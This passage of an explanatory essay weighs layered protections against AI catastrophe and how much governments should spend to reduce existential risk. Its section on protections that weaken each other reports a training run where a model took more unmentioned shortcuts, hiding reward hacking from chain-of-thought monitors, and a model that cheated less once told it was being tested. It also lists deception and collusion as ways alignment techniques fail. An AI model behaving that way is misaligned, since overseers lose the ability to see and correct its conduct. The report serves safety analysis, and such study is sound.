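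They then considered seven conditions that might defeat a technique. Developers may refuse to accept the added expense or loss of performance, often called the safety tax. AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. Models may learn early in training to fake good aims, or may collude with each other. Narrow training on a bad task, such as writing insecure code, may make a model misbehave in many other areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Checking work may be about as hard as doing it. Good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations.

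Dung and Mai assessed the 49 combinations by argument, using published research where it existed, and ran no experiments. A "Yes" in the table means the condition could make the technique fail.

| Technique | Safety tax | Extreme or sudden capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Work hard to check | Poor generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
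| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap, but the same five conditions could defeat all three, largely because they all adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities. Using them together may therefore give much less protection than their number suggests. Most of these conditions would not defeat Scientist AI or iterated amplification, but competing companies are unlikely to pay for them, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects pursue such methods. They also see promise in combining debate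 with representation engineering, since poor generalisation is the only condition in the table that could defeat both. But in 2025 they knew of no leading model trained by debate, and nobody had shown that the two techniques work together.

The table cannot be used to calculate a probability of failure. A "yes" means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing when the condition holds, and two techniques with the same weakness may still fail on different occasions. If each fails in 20% of the cases where the condition holds, and they fail independently within those cases, both fail in only 4% of them. The table also does not show how likely the conditions are.

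Some entries also conflict with Dung and Mai's discussion. They write that in iterated amplification, the AI systems working on parts of a task might deceive or collude, which would give that technique four weaknesses instead of two. They also treat very high capability as a definite weakness of Scientist AI. Their analysis covers only ways of building and training a safe system. It leaves out monitoring, pre-release tests and regulation, which may fail for different reasons. They call the analysis exploratory and expect later evidence to change it.

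A less reliable protection can be the better one to add if its failures coincide less often with those of the existing protection. Suppose the existing protection fails 10% of the time. If we add one that fails only 5% of the time, but always when the first has failed too, both fail 5% of the time. If we instead add a crude one that fails 40% of the time, independently of the first, both fail 4% of the time.

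### Four survival stories

The same reasoning can be used to estimate the whole risk. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive AI, any one of which would be enough. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful. In the alignment story, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. In the oversight story, some of these systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

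The three philosophers see serious difficulties with each story. A technical plateau would have to last despite enormous investment and the use of AI to improve AI. A ban needs worldwide agreement, even though every participant could gain by continuing to develop AI. AI systems may compete with people for resources and resist human control, which makes alignment harder. Oversight relies on people and shutdown switches that sometimes fail.

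To estimate the probability of doom, they compare the four stories to four biased coins. Humanity tosses the coins one at a time and survives as soon as one lands heads, so it is destroyed only if all four land tails. Each coin's chance of landing heads is the probability that its story succeeds given that all the earlier ones have failed.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Probability of doom |
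|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Hopes for alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Hopes for a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist gives each story nine times the chance the pessimist does, and the pessimist's estimate of doom is 6,561 times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's figures are unreasonable and that the risk is at least about 5%. Even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work to bring the risk down to 5%.

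Their "doom" covers extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not an AI government that leaves people free in their personal lives. Their results also cover a few thousand years, so they are not comparable with estimates for the next decade. The long period matters most for oversight. An independent 0.1% chance of failure each year gives a 63% chance of at least one failure over 1,000 years and 95% over 3,000. If safety methods improved enough to halve the yearly risk every century, the total chance of failure would never exceed about 18%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that new capabilities will sometimes advance faster than safety work, and that enough of these dangerous periods would still bring disaster.

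Each probability already takes the earlier failures into account, so the multiplication does not assume that the stories are independent. That adjustment is hard to make. If alignment has failed and AI systems are working against people, oversight is harder too, as the three philosophers acknowledge. Suppose the moderate optimist therefore lowers the chance that oversight succeeds from 50% to 20%. The probability of doom then rises from 6.25% to 10%.

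The answer also depends on the number of stories. Adding a fifth with a 50% chance of success would halve every figure in the last column, and Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other stories. The calculation helps two people find where they disagree, but it provides no independent evidence of how large the risk is.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Protections can also act at different stages of a disaster. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg divide the path to extinction into three steps: a catastrophe begins, it grows to a global scale, and it then kills everyone. Prevention makes the first step less likely, response the second and resilience the third. The probability of extinction is the product of the probabilities of the three steps, each given that the earlier steps have happened.

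In a hypothetical example, there is a 10% chance that someone uses AI to make and release a dangerous pathogen, a 20% chance that it then spreads around the world, and a 5% chance that a worldwide outbreak kills everyone. The risk of extinction is 0.1%, and halving any of the three figures halves it. Refusing dangerous requests lowers the first figure (prevention), detecting the outbreak early lowers the second (response), and maintaining food and power during a pandemic lowers the third (resilience). A funder should therefore look for the step where halving the probability is cheapest, which may be one that others have neglected.

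Resilience protects less against an AI catastrophe than against extinction. A pandemic that kills billions is already a catastrophe, so protecting the survivors reduces the harm but not the probability of catastrophe.

An AI takeover is different because a system capable of it would probably attack the response as well. Once such a system is acting freely, the chances of stopping it and of recovering afterwards may both be close to zero. Response would then be useful mainly against escaped systems that are still too weak to defeat it, and most of the remaining value would be in prevention.

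### When one protection weakens another

Adding a protection can damage an existing one. Many AI models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and developers can monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Developers also use training to discourage misbehaviour. If a training penalty affects the written reasoning, it may teach the model to stop mentioning its misbehaviour there.

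Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a case of this from a small training run with a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

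If a monitor caught every shortcut the model mentioned and no others, the share it missed would have more than tripled. The number it missed would have roughly quadrupled, if the signs in the solutions are a good guide to how many shortcuts the model took. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

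This was one small run, not part of any production model, and such pressure may not always do this much damage. OpenAI presented evidence that a similar accident had not made its models harder to monitor, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with the company's analysis. After repeated accidents of the same kind at Anthropic, Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warned that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehaviour look like an honest mistake.

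One protection can also weaken another by changing how people react. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safeguard that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and ten years later a stronger system defeats the safeguard and destroys humanity. Oversight prevents the accident, but it also removes a chance of a cultural plateau, in which the accident would have led people to ban further development.

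They recommend work that makes a ban more likely after an accident or a near miss. Publicising near misses seems the best form of this work, since it lets people prevent the harm and still learn from the danger. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, because an accident is certain to do harm and may not lead to a ban.

A safeguard may make a system just safe enough for its developer to release while it is still too dangerous for everyone else. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes this as a dangerous valley. Models that recognise tests also weaken every protection that relies on testing. In tentative results from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), telling Anthropic's Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark cut its rate of cheating from 34% to 7%.

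### Choosing what to add

Karnofsky prefers a "playbook" to a plan. He uses "plan" to mean a series of difficult goals that people must all achieve to avoid failure, which is the default. The measures in his playbook are closer to backups, because each can help even if people neglect the others. Even a little success with one measure helps somewhat, and more success helps more.

His playbook has four parts. The first is alignment research, and the second is a set of standards under which developers would not deploy or greatly enlarge a dangerous system without strong evidence that it was secure and aligned. He argued that even a loose, voluntary standard would help, because a company that broke it would risk bad publicity and unhappy staff, and governments might later turn it into law. The third part is an AI company that is more careful than its rivals but successful enough to pay for safety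 research and set an example. The fourth is security against theft, which could gain months even if it only delayed thieves.

Karnofsky thought the careful company had the greatest potential to do harm, since it might speed up AI development and outsiders cannot easily judge its leaders. He disclosed a conflict of interest, as his wife is president of Anthropic. Standards are also risky because they may slow careful developers and let reckless ones overtake them.

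His four measures partly back each other up, but they also depend on each other. In his account, humanity has to make the first very powerful systems safe and then stop anyone from deploying dangerous ones. Even an excellent alignment method achieves little if some developers refuse to use it, so stronger standards make it more valuable. A funder who supports only one part of the playbook is therefore relying on others to support the rest.

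Some people want an indefinite pause on AI, while others want the United States to win a race with China. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd looks for measures that help, or at least do little harm, according to many such views, and picks those most neglected relative to the good they could do. This protects against being wrong about which strategy is best, just as varied layers protect against any one kind of failure.

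Todd's 2026 list has eleven priorities. Several aim to prevent loss of control or misuse: faster alignment research, independent testing of what models can do, and better security at AI companies. Others prepare a response, including agreed red lines, an off-switch, and a worked-out plan for an international slowdown. Against engineered pandemics, he recommends monitoring wastewater for unknown pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and cleaning indoor air. He also wants to keep any one company or country from dominating, prepare for questions such as the treatment of digital minds, use AI for all of this work, and bring more people into it. The last priority is to improve the list, because any of these measures could make things worse.

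Todd doesn't estimate how much each measure would reduce the risk, so the list isn't enough to decide how to divide a budget. Identifying common causes of failure helps with part of that decision. Red lines, emergency plans and a prepared slowdown all fail if a company automates its AI research in secret, because nobody outside would know it was time to act. Independent testing and tracking of computing power make such secrecy less likely, so part of their value is that they make the other three more likely to work. Security has a similar advantage, because a stolen model is no longer subject to the testing, monitoring and access rules of the company that built it.

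## What a small reduction is worth to people alive today

To divide a budget among protections, people need to estimate how much a reduction in risk is worth. When governments write safety rules for cars or drinking water, they put a price on small changes in people's chance of dying. Several economists have applied that price to catastrophes, including one caused by AI, counting only people alive now.

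### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average the change would prevent one death among them. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It describes how people trade money for safety when the risk is small. It is not the price of any particular person's life, and it does not mean that anyone would accept death for $10 million.

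Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Economists can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or observe what they spend on bicycle helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra they earn for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on wages. For 2021, the Department of Transportation used a central figure of $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, and two other federal bodies used about $12 million. The $10 million that appears in calculations about AI is rounder and slightly lower than these central figures.

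If a measure lowers everyone's risk of death by one in a million, it prevents 330 expected deaths among 330 million Americans. At $10 million per death, preventing them is worth $3.3 billion, or $10 per person. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by one microdoom is therefore worth $3.3 billion to Americans alone, if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

A grant adviser hesitated to pay $1 billion for a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, which would be worth $330 billion. A charity with a small budget may still have better uses for $1 billion. But a government that will pay $10 million to prevent one expected road death would need a reason to pay less to prevent one expected death from AI.

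The sum counts only deaths, so it gives no value to preventing a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive.

### Jones's rule

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, uses the same value to work out how much a country should spend. In his model, a typical person divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. The risk of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. The person chooses x to make the following as large as possible:

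u(c) + (1 − δ(x))V, with c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the utility, or satisfaction, that a person gets from consumption. V is the utility of the rest of the person's life if no catastrophe happens, discounted because it lies in the future.

At the best choice, moving one more dollar from consumption to safety brings no further gain. That dollar would have added u′(c) to utility if the person had consumed it. Spent on safety, it adds the fall in risk times V. The two must be equal:

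u′(c) = −δ′(x)V.

Jones then introduces the elasticity of risk, η, which is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. In symbols, η = −δ′(x)x/δ(x), so −δ′(x) equals ηδ/x. Substituting this and rearranging gives the rule:

x/c = η × δ × V/(u′(c)c).

Dividing V by u′(c) converts it from utility into dollars, and dividing the result by c converts it into years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

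For a cautious estimate, Jones assumes an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. The ratio of safety spending to consumption is then 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. At this very low elasticity, doubling the spending would only lower the risk from 1% to 0.993%. The justified spending is still large because the value of life is so high.

In dollars, the rule gives 0.01 × 1% × $10 million, or $1,000 per person. That is 1.8% of consumption if people pay it all in one year. If they spread it over the ten years before the danger arrives, it is 0.18% a year, or about $33 billion a year for the United States.

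### From the rule to a budget

The elasticity itself depends on how much people spend, so Jones needs a formula for the risk. Jones's draft of March 2025 uses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Money can remove only a share φ of it, so even unlimited spending leaves (1 − φ)δ₀. N is the number of people who each spend x, and α describes how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones sets α using a more intuitive quantity, ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. The last parameter, T, is the number of years in which people can spend before the danger arrives.

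In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Spending one year's GDP would thus lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second would lower it to 0.625%. Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the draft's answer.

| Assumption | Best spending per year, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
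|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Value of a statistical life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

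More effective spending doesn't always justify a larger budget. If spending a year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk, the country removes most of that risk sooner and can then stop spending.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew the initial risk from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, and the other uncertain values from similarly wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of them and zero in 33.1%. When Jones allowed initial risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Jones concludes in the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases it considers.

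Nothing is the right amount to spend when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones approximates this condition as

ξ × T × W < 1,

where W is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, as a share of a year's GDP. In the baseline, W is 60%, because the removable risk is 0.5% and a life ten years from now is worth about 120 years of consumption today. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so Jones recommends spending. If the initial risk, the removable share or the effectiveness of money were five times smaller, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

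### Ten years of costs

The draft's results do not match the basic calculation. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, reduces the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. The recommended budget costs about $134,000 per person over the decade, for a reduction worth about $33,000 per person.

The mismatch seems to come from the units. The draft treats the whole decade as one period and sets that period's income to 1. Remaining life is worth 120 years of consumption, so the calculation should use 12 decades, but it uses 120. This overstates the value of safety relative to its cost by a factor of ten. Correcting the error has the same effect as dividing the initial risk by ten. The best budget then falls to zero in every row of the table, including the baseline, and in roughly 85% of the main simulations.

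The budget is large again if the risk is higher than 1%. After the correction, it is 8.3% of GDP for an initial risk of 5% and 15.8% for a risk of 10%. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5%, though with no end date, and Hubinger puts it above 10% for the next ten years. Anyone who accepts such figures and Jones's other assumptions still gets the percentages in the draft.

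The corrected baseline is also very pessimistic about what the first few billion dollars can do. US GDP is about $31 trillion, so if spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, the first reductions cost roughly $9 billion per microdoom. The median estimate for technical safety research is $27 million per 100 microdooms, which is about 33,000 times cheaper per microdoom. Jones's formula doesn't account for a few unusually cost-effective opportunities that people could take first.

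Some spending is therefore easier to justify than spending 8% of GDP. A $10 billion programme is worth its cost to Americans if it lowers the risk by a little over three in a million. Spending 1% of GDP a year for a decade would cost about $3.1 trillion, so it would have to lower the risk by nearly a tenth of a percentage point. That would remove about a tenth of the risk if the risk is 1%, or about a hundredth if it is 10%.

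### A list of measures for one government

Shulman and Thornley ask whether the US government should pay for a particular list of measures, so they don't need a formula for the effect of money. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their risk figures come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, they combine to 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. At that rate, an average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

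The list includes vaccine prototypes, protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley expect all of it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation then has three steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so a reduction of 0.1 points prevents about 180,000 expected deaths among 330 million Americans.
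2. At $7 million each, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the whole benefit comes only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The measures pass the test even with these cautious values. With the values Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable (a 0.5-point reduction, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

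The value of the reduction depends on its size, which they put at 0.1 percentage points. They support that figure by asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that match what we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This is a judgment, but a fairly modest one, since it amounts to removing about a twentieth of the decade's risk.

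AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, and most of the rest would go to preventing pandemics, so the total is a poor guide to AI in particular. At the same cautious values, the AI portion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or about one part in 700 of the AI risk that Ord's figure implies for a decade.

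Shulman and Thornley also argue that a democratic government could not keep to the policy some philosophers favor, which is to prevent extinction mainly for the sake of the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Many voters do not share that concern, and it would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk. Cost-benefit analysis is already a standard tool of government, and under it people pay only for safety that is worth the price to them. About 80% of the years of American life that the measures would save belong to people already alive, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, alone exceeds the cost.

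The same reasoning gives countries a motive to cooperate. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious estimates, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

### When everyone might die together

Workers who take extra pay for a dangerous job expect their family, friends and country to survive even if the job kills them. Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, and Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, ask whether extinction is worse than the sum of everyone's individual deaths. People may also care about their culture or about work that others would continue, in which case the sum understates the loss.

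Government spending on preventing extinction implies a lower value for small reductions in risk. Chevalier looks at asteroids, which can also kill everyone and whose deflection protects all countries at once. On a generous estimate, the United States spent about $3 billion finding asteroids and successfully pushing one off course in a test. Chevalier guesses that this halved the danger, cutting the risk by about 12 in a million over ten years. The country therefore paid about $0.75 million per expected American death avoided, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's approach would suggest.

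This is weak evidence that people care less about dying together, because a buyer who pays a low price may have been willing to pay more. Chevalier rules this out by assuming that the government could have bought further reductions at the same rate, but the programme may have been a bargain. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA. Chevalier suggests that the public may be unable to judge whether spending on a very unlikely disaster is adequate, and expects spending on AI risk to be even harder to judge.

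Pindyck and Martin (2017) note in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* that the value of a statistical life describes only small changes in risk. They expect that people would pay much more to avoid certain death or a large chance of it. Multiplying the value by a whole country's population also gives a total that makes little sense. At $10 million each, 330 million lives are worth $3,300 trillion, about a century of US GDP, which Americans could never pay.

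The method is therefore more reliable for partial reductions than for removing a large risk. At this price, a reduction of one in a million comes to $10 per person, and people make safety decisions of that size all the time. A reduction of a full percentage point would come to $100,000 per person, more than a year's average income, and no study of wages or smoke alarms shows what people would give up for a reduction that large.

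Shulman and Thornley also check their result with a method common in health economics, which values a year of life in good health at a fixed sum. At $100,000 per year, the same reduction of 0.1 points would be worth about $412 billion. This only just exceeds the cost of the measures, because the method puts a much lower value on a life.

### What the money would do

Jones compares AI with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones does not claim this was the right amount. Lashkari objects that COVID-19 had clear victims and well-defined costs, while nobody knows exactly what investing in AI safety would involve. Many proposals would change how quickly companies develop AI, so a dollar figure for safety leaves out the growth a country might give up. Jones covered that lost growth in a separate model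 in 2024.

Lashkari suggests that people who cannot settle on one probability could instead consider every plausible estimate of the risk and choose the policy with the best result under the worst estimate. This usually favours caution, but not always more spending. If the worst plausible case is that AI is very dangerous and money makes no difference, people following this rule would keep their money.

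A reasonable reply is that a government can act without knowing precisely how much its spending will help, because it can fund research in stages and stop if the work achieves nothing. Jones also accepts that the right amount to spend is unknown, but told Gilson (2026) that even a 1% risk justifies action that is "economically large and meaningful". A 1% risk justifies such action only if some available action works well enough, which the calculation assumes but does not show.

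### Several catastrophes and one budget

Reducing AI risk also competes with addressing other dangers for money. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a country should not always prevent every catastrophe that seems worth preventing on its own.

In Martin and Pindyck's example, two catastrophes will certainly happen unless people prevent them. Each would halve future consumption, and preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, now and later. People would give up as much as 40% to prevent one of the two, so preventing either one passes the ordinary test. But they would give up at most 60% to prevent both. Someone who has already given up 40% has 60% left, and would give up at most another 20 points, a third of the remainder, to prevent the second catastrophe. Since that costs 35% of the remainder, it is better to prevent one and let the other happen.

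In the full model, each project i has a benefit Bᵢ and a cost Kᵢ, both measured in utility. The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

(1 + sum of the B's) / (product of the (1 + K)'s).

Each sacrifice hurts more when people have already made others, so sacrifices multiply while benefits add. Starting with the best single project can therefore lead to the wrong set. Suppose a large project has a benefit of 1 and requires a sacrifice of 0.5, while two smaller ones each have a benefit of 0.6 and require a sacrifice of 0.25. A set's score is (1 + total benefit) divided by the product of (1 + sacrifice) for each project. The large project alone scores 1.33 and either small one alone scores 1.28, but the two small ones together score 1.41, the highest of any set. Adding the large project to them lowers the score to 1.37.

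Martin and Pindyck applied the formula to seven dangers, using rough estimates and leaving AI out. Each danger was worth the cost of preventing when considered alone. But if people were moderately averse to losing consumption, it was best to prevent only five and accept the risk of a climate catastrophe and of earthquakes. If they were more averse, preventing a climate catastrophe became worthwhile, but preventing bioterrorism and storms no longer was.

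This is a serious objection to a plan to spend 8% or 16% of GDP on AI alone, but it hardly affects a $10 billion programme, which costs about 0.03% of one year's GDP. For a few small projects, the formula gives nearly the same answer as the ordinary test of whether the benefit exceeds the cost. That test can still fail when there are many small projects. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, preventing each of many small catastrophes is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, yet a country should prevent only 17 of them.

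### What people spend now

AI safety spending is hard to total reliably, partly because it is unclear what to count. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a summary of work by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, describes spending on the risk as "close to zero", and Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". A post titled *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* says spending is more than a thousand times too low (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). A commenter replied that such a claim needs an estimate of how much risk each dollar removes.

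The known individual budgets look small by any of these standards. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in grants for AI safety research from the US National Science Foundation. These grants would be worth their cost to Americans if they lowered the risk by six in a billion. The United States budgeted about $300 million for asteroid defence in 2025. Lashkari puts American spending on climate change at 0.6–1.2% of GDP and investment in AI at about 1%. By comparison, Jones, in slides from August 2025, calls spending $100 billion a year on reducing AI risk, a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward to justify".

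Economists would expect a shortfall, because whoever pays for safety gets only a small part of the benefit. Andrew Leigh's lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), which uses Jones's results, adds that a government that prevents a disaster has nothing visible to show voters for the money. Chevalier reported in September 2025 that the US government had kept asteroid defence in its 2026 budget plans while cutting spending on AI risk.

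## How future generations change the value

The value of a statistical life reflects what people will pay for their own safety, so it leaves out everyone who might live later. Some philosophers think extinction would be bad mostly because it would prevent all future generations from existing. If they are right, a very small partial reduction in risk could be worth far more than people alive today would pay for it.

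### Bostrom's calculation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a well-known calculation of this kind in 2013. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a hundred years, there will be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point, or one in a hundred million, would then save an expected 10^16 × 10^(−8) = 10^8 (a hundred million) lives.

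The same reduction prevents about 80 expected deaths among the eight billion people alive now, so counting future generations raises its value by a factor of more than a million. Bostrom called the scenario conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. David Thorstad (2023), a philosopher now at Vanderbilt University, collects larger estimates in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. For example, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill consider a future with 10^36 lives across the Milky Way.

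These figures depend on treating a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a death. Someone who sees no moral reason to create additional happy people can reject the calculation on that ground. Thorstad accepts the assumption for the sake of argument and objects to the arithmetic.

### If the risk never falls

Humanity can have a billion-year future only if it survives a billion years of danger. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* begins with a model by Toby Ord in which every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

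V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth 4v, or four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose a measure cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. Its value follows in three steps:

1. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving this century rises by fr.
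2. Surviving the century secures its value and the expected value of everything after it, which is v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r.
3. The measure is worth fr × v/r = fv.

A given percentage cut in risk is worth the same whether r is high or low, because a higher r means that the measure removes more danger but protects a proportionally shorter future. If the risk is 20%, a 10% cut removes 2 percentage points and protects a future worth 5v. If the risk is 1%, the same cut removes 0.1 points and protects a future worth 100v. In both cases the cut is worth 0.1v, a tenth of the value of one century.

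A fixed absolute reduction in risk is worth less when the risk is higher. A reduction of one percentage point is worth 0.5v if the risk is 2% per century but 0.05v if it is 20%. Thorstad concludes that people who believe the risk is high cannot use that belief to show that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

A tenth of a century of human life is still a great deal. If a century holds ten billion lives, a 1% cut in risk is worth a hundred million of them, the same number that Bostrom calculated. But when the risk is 20%, a 1% cut is 0.2 percentage points, which is 200,000 times the reduction Bostrom considered. If the risk stays that high, counting future generations makes a reduction about five times as valuable as counting only this century's people.

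### If later centuries are worth more

Future centuries may have more people living better lives. Thorstad considers three cases, in which a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries from now, the square of that number, or its cube. The table shows what a 1% cut in this century's risk is worth in each case.

| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
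|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01v | 0.01v |
| Linear | 0.05v | 5v |
| Quadratic | 0.45v | 4,995v |
| Cubic | 6v | 7.5 million v |

Growth helps much more when the risk is low, because humanity is then more likely to survive until the valuable centuries. However, all of these growth curves start slowly. In the online discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of the paper, one commenter expected a civilisation to expand very fast and then level off, and estimated that a century could eventually be worth more than a billion times as much as this one. If value reached that level in the third century, a 1% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 6 million v, even with a 20% risk in every century. Thorstad's result therefore depends on slow growth as well as high risk.

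Thorstad's main evidence for slow growth is demographic. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most developed countries, and demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion. In one projection that Thorstad cites, births settle at 1.66 per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people ever live. This is a good reason to doubt that humans will multiply until they fill the space available. But it has little bearing on digital minds, which Thorstad acknowledges might be far more likely to multiply this way if someone designed them to value expansion.

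### Risk per century and risk over a billion years

Thorstad also objects that Bostrom's reduction is larger than it sounds, because it is a reduction in cumulative risk, the probability of extinction at some point in the whole billion years. If the risk of extinction in each century is r, the chance of surviving all ten million centuries is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For this chance to reach even one in a hundred million, r must be no higher than about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million). That is roughly 100,000 times lower than a risk of 20% per century.

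People alive today could not achieve this alone, because later generations would have to keep the risk that low. But each generation would bear only a tiny part of the loss if it failed, and nobody alive today can monitor or punish those later generations.

But most of the value does not depend on humanity surviving the full billion years. At a risk of 1.8 in a million per century, humanity would last about 540,000 centuries on average. With a billion lives per century, lowering this century's risk by one in a hundred million would save about 5 million lives. That is a twentieth of Bostrom's figure, but still tens of thousands of times the benefit to people alive now. The value of reducing risk today depends mainly on how low the risk is in later centuries.

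For the same reason, a measure against one danger is worth less if others remain. Thorstad re-examines a proposal to spend $250 billion on lowering the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. The proposal's most favourable estimate was about 13 cents per year of life saved. If the total risk is 20% per century and the programme lowers risk only this century, the cost rises to at least $250 per year of life saved. A measure against AI risk loses value in a similar way unless something also reduces the danger from pandemics and war.

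### The time of perils

The time of perils is the hypothesis that catastrophic risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Many people who worry about extinction believe it, and it greatly changes the value of reducing risk now.

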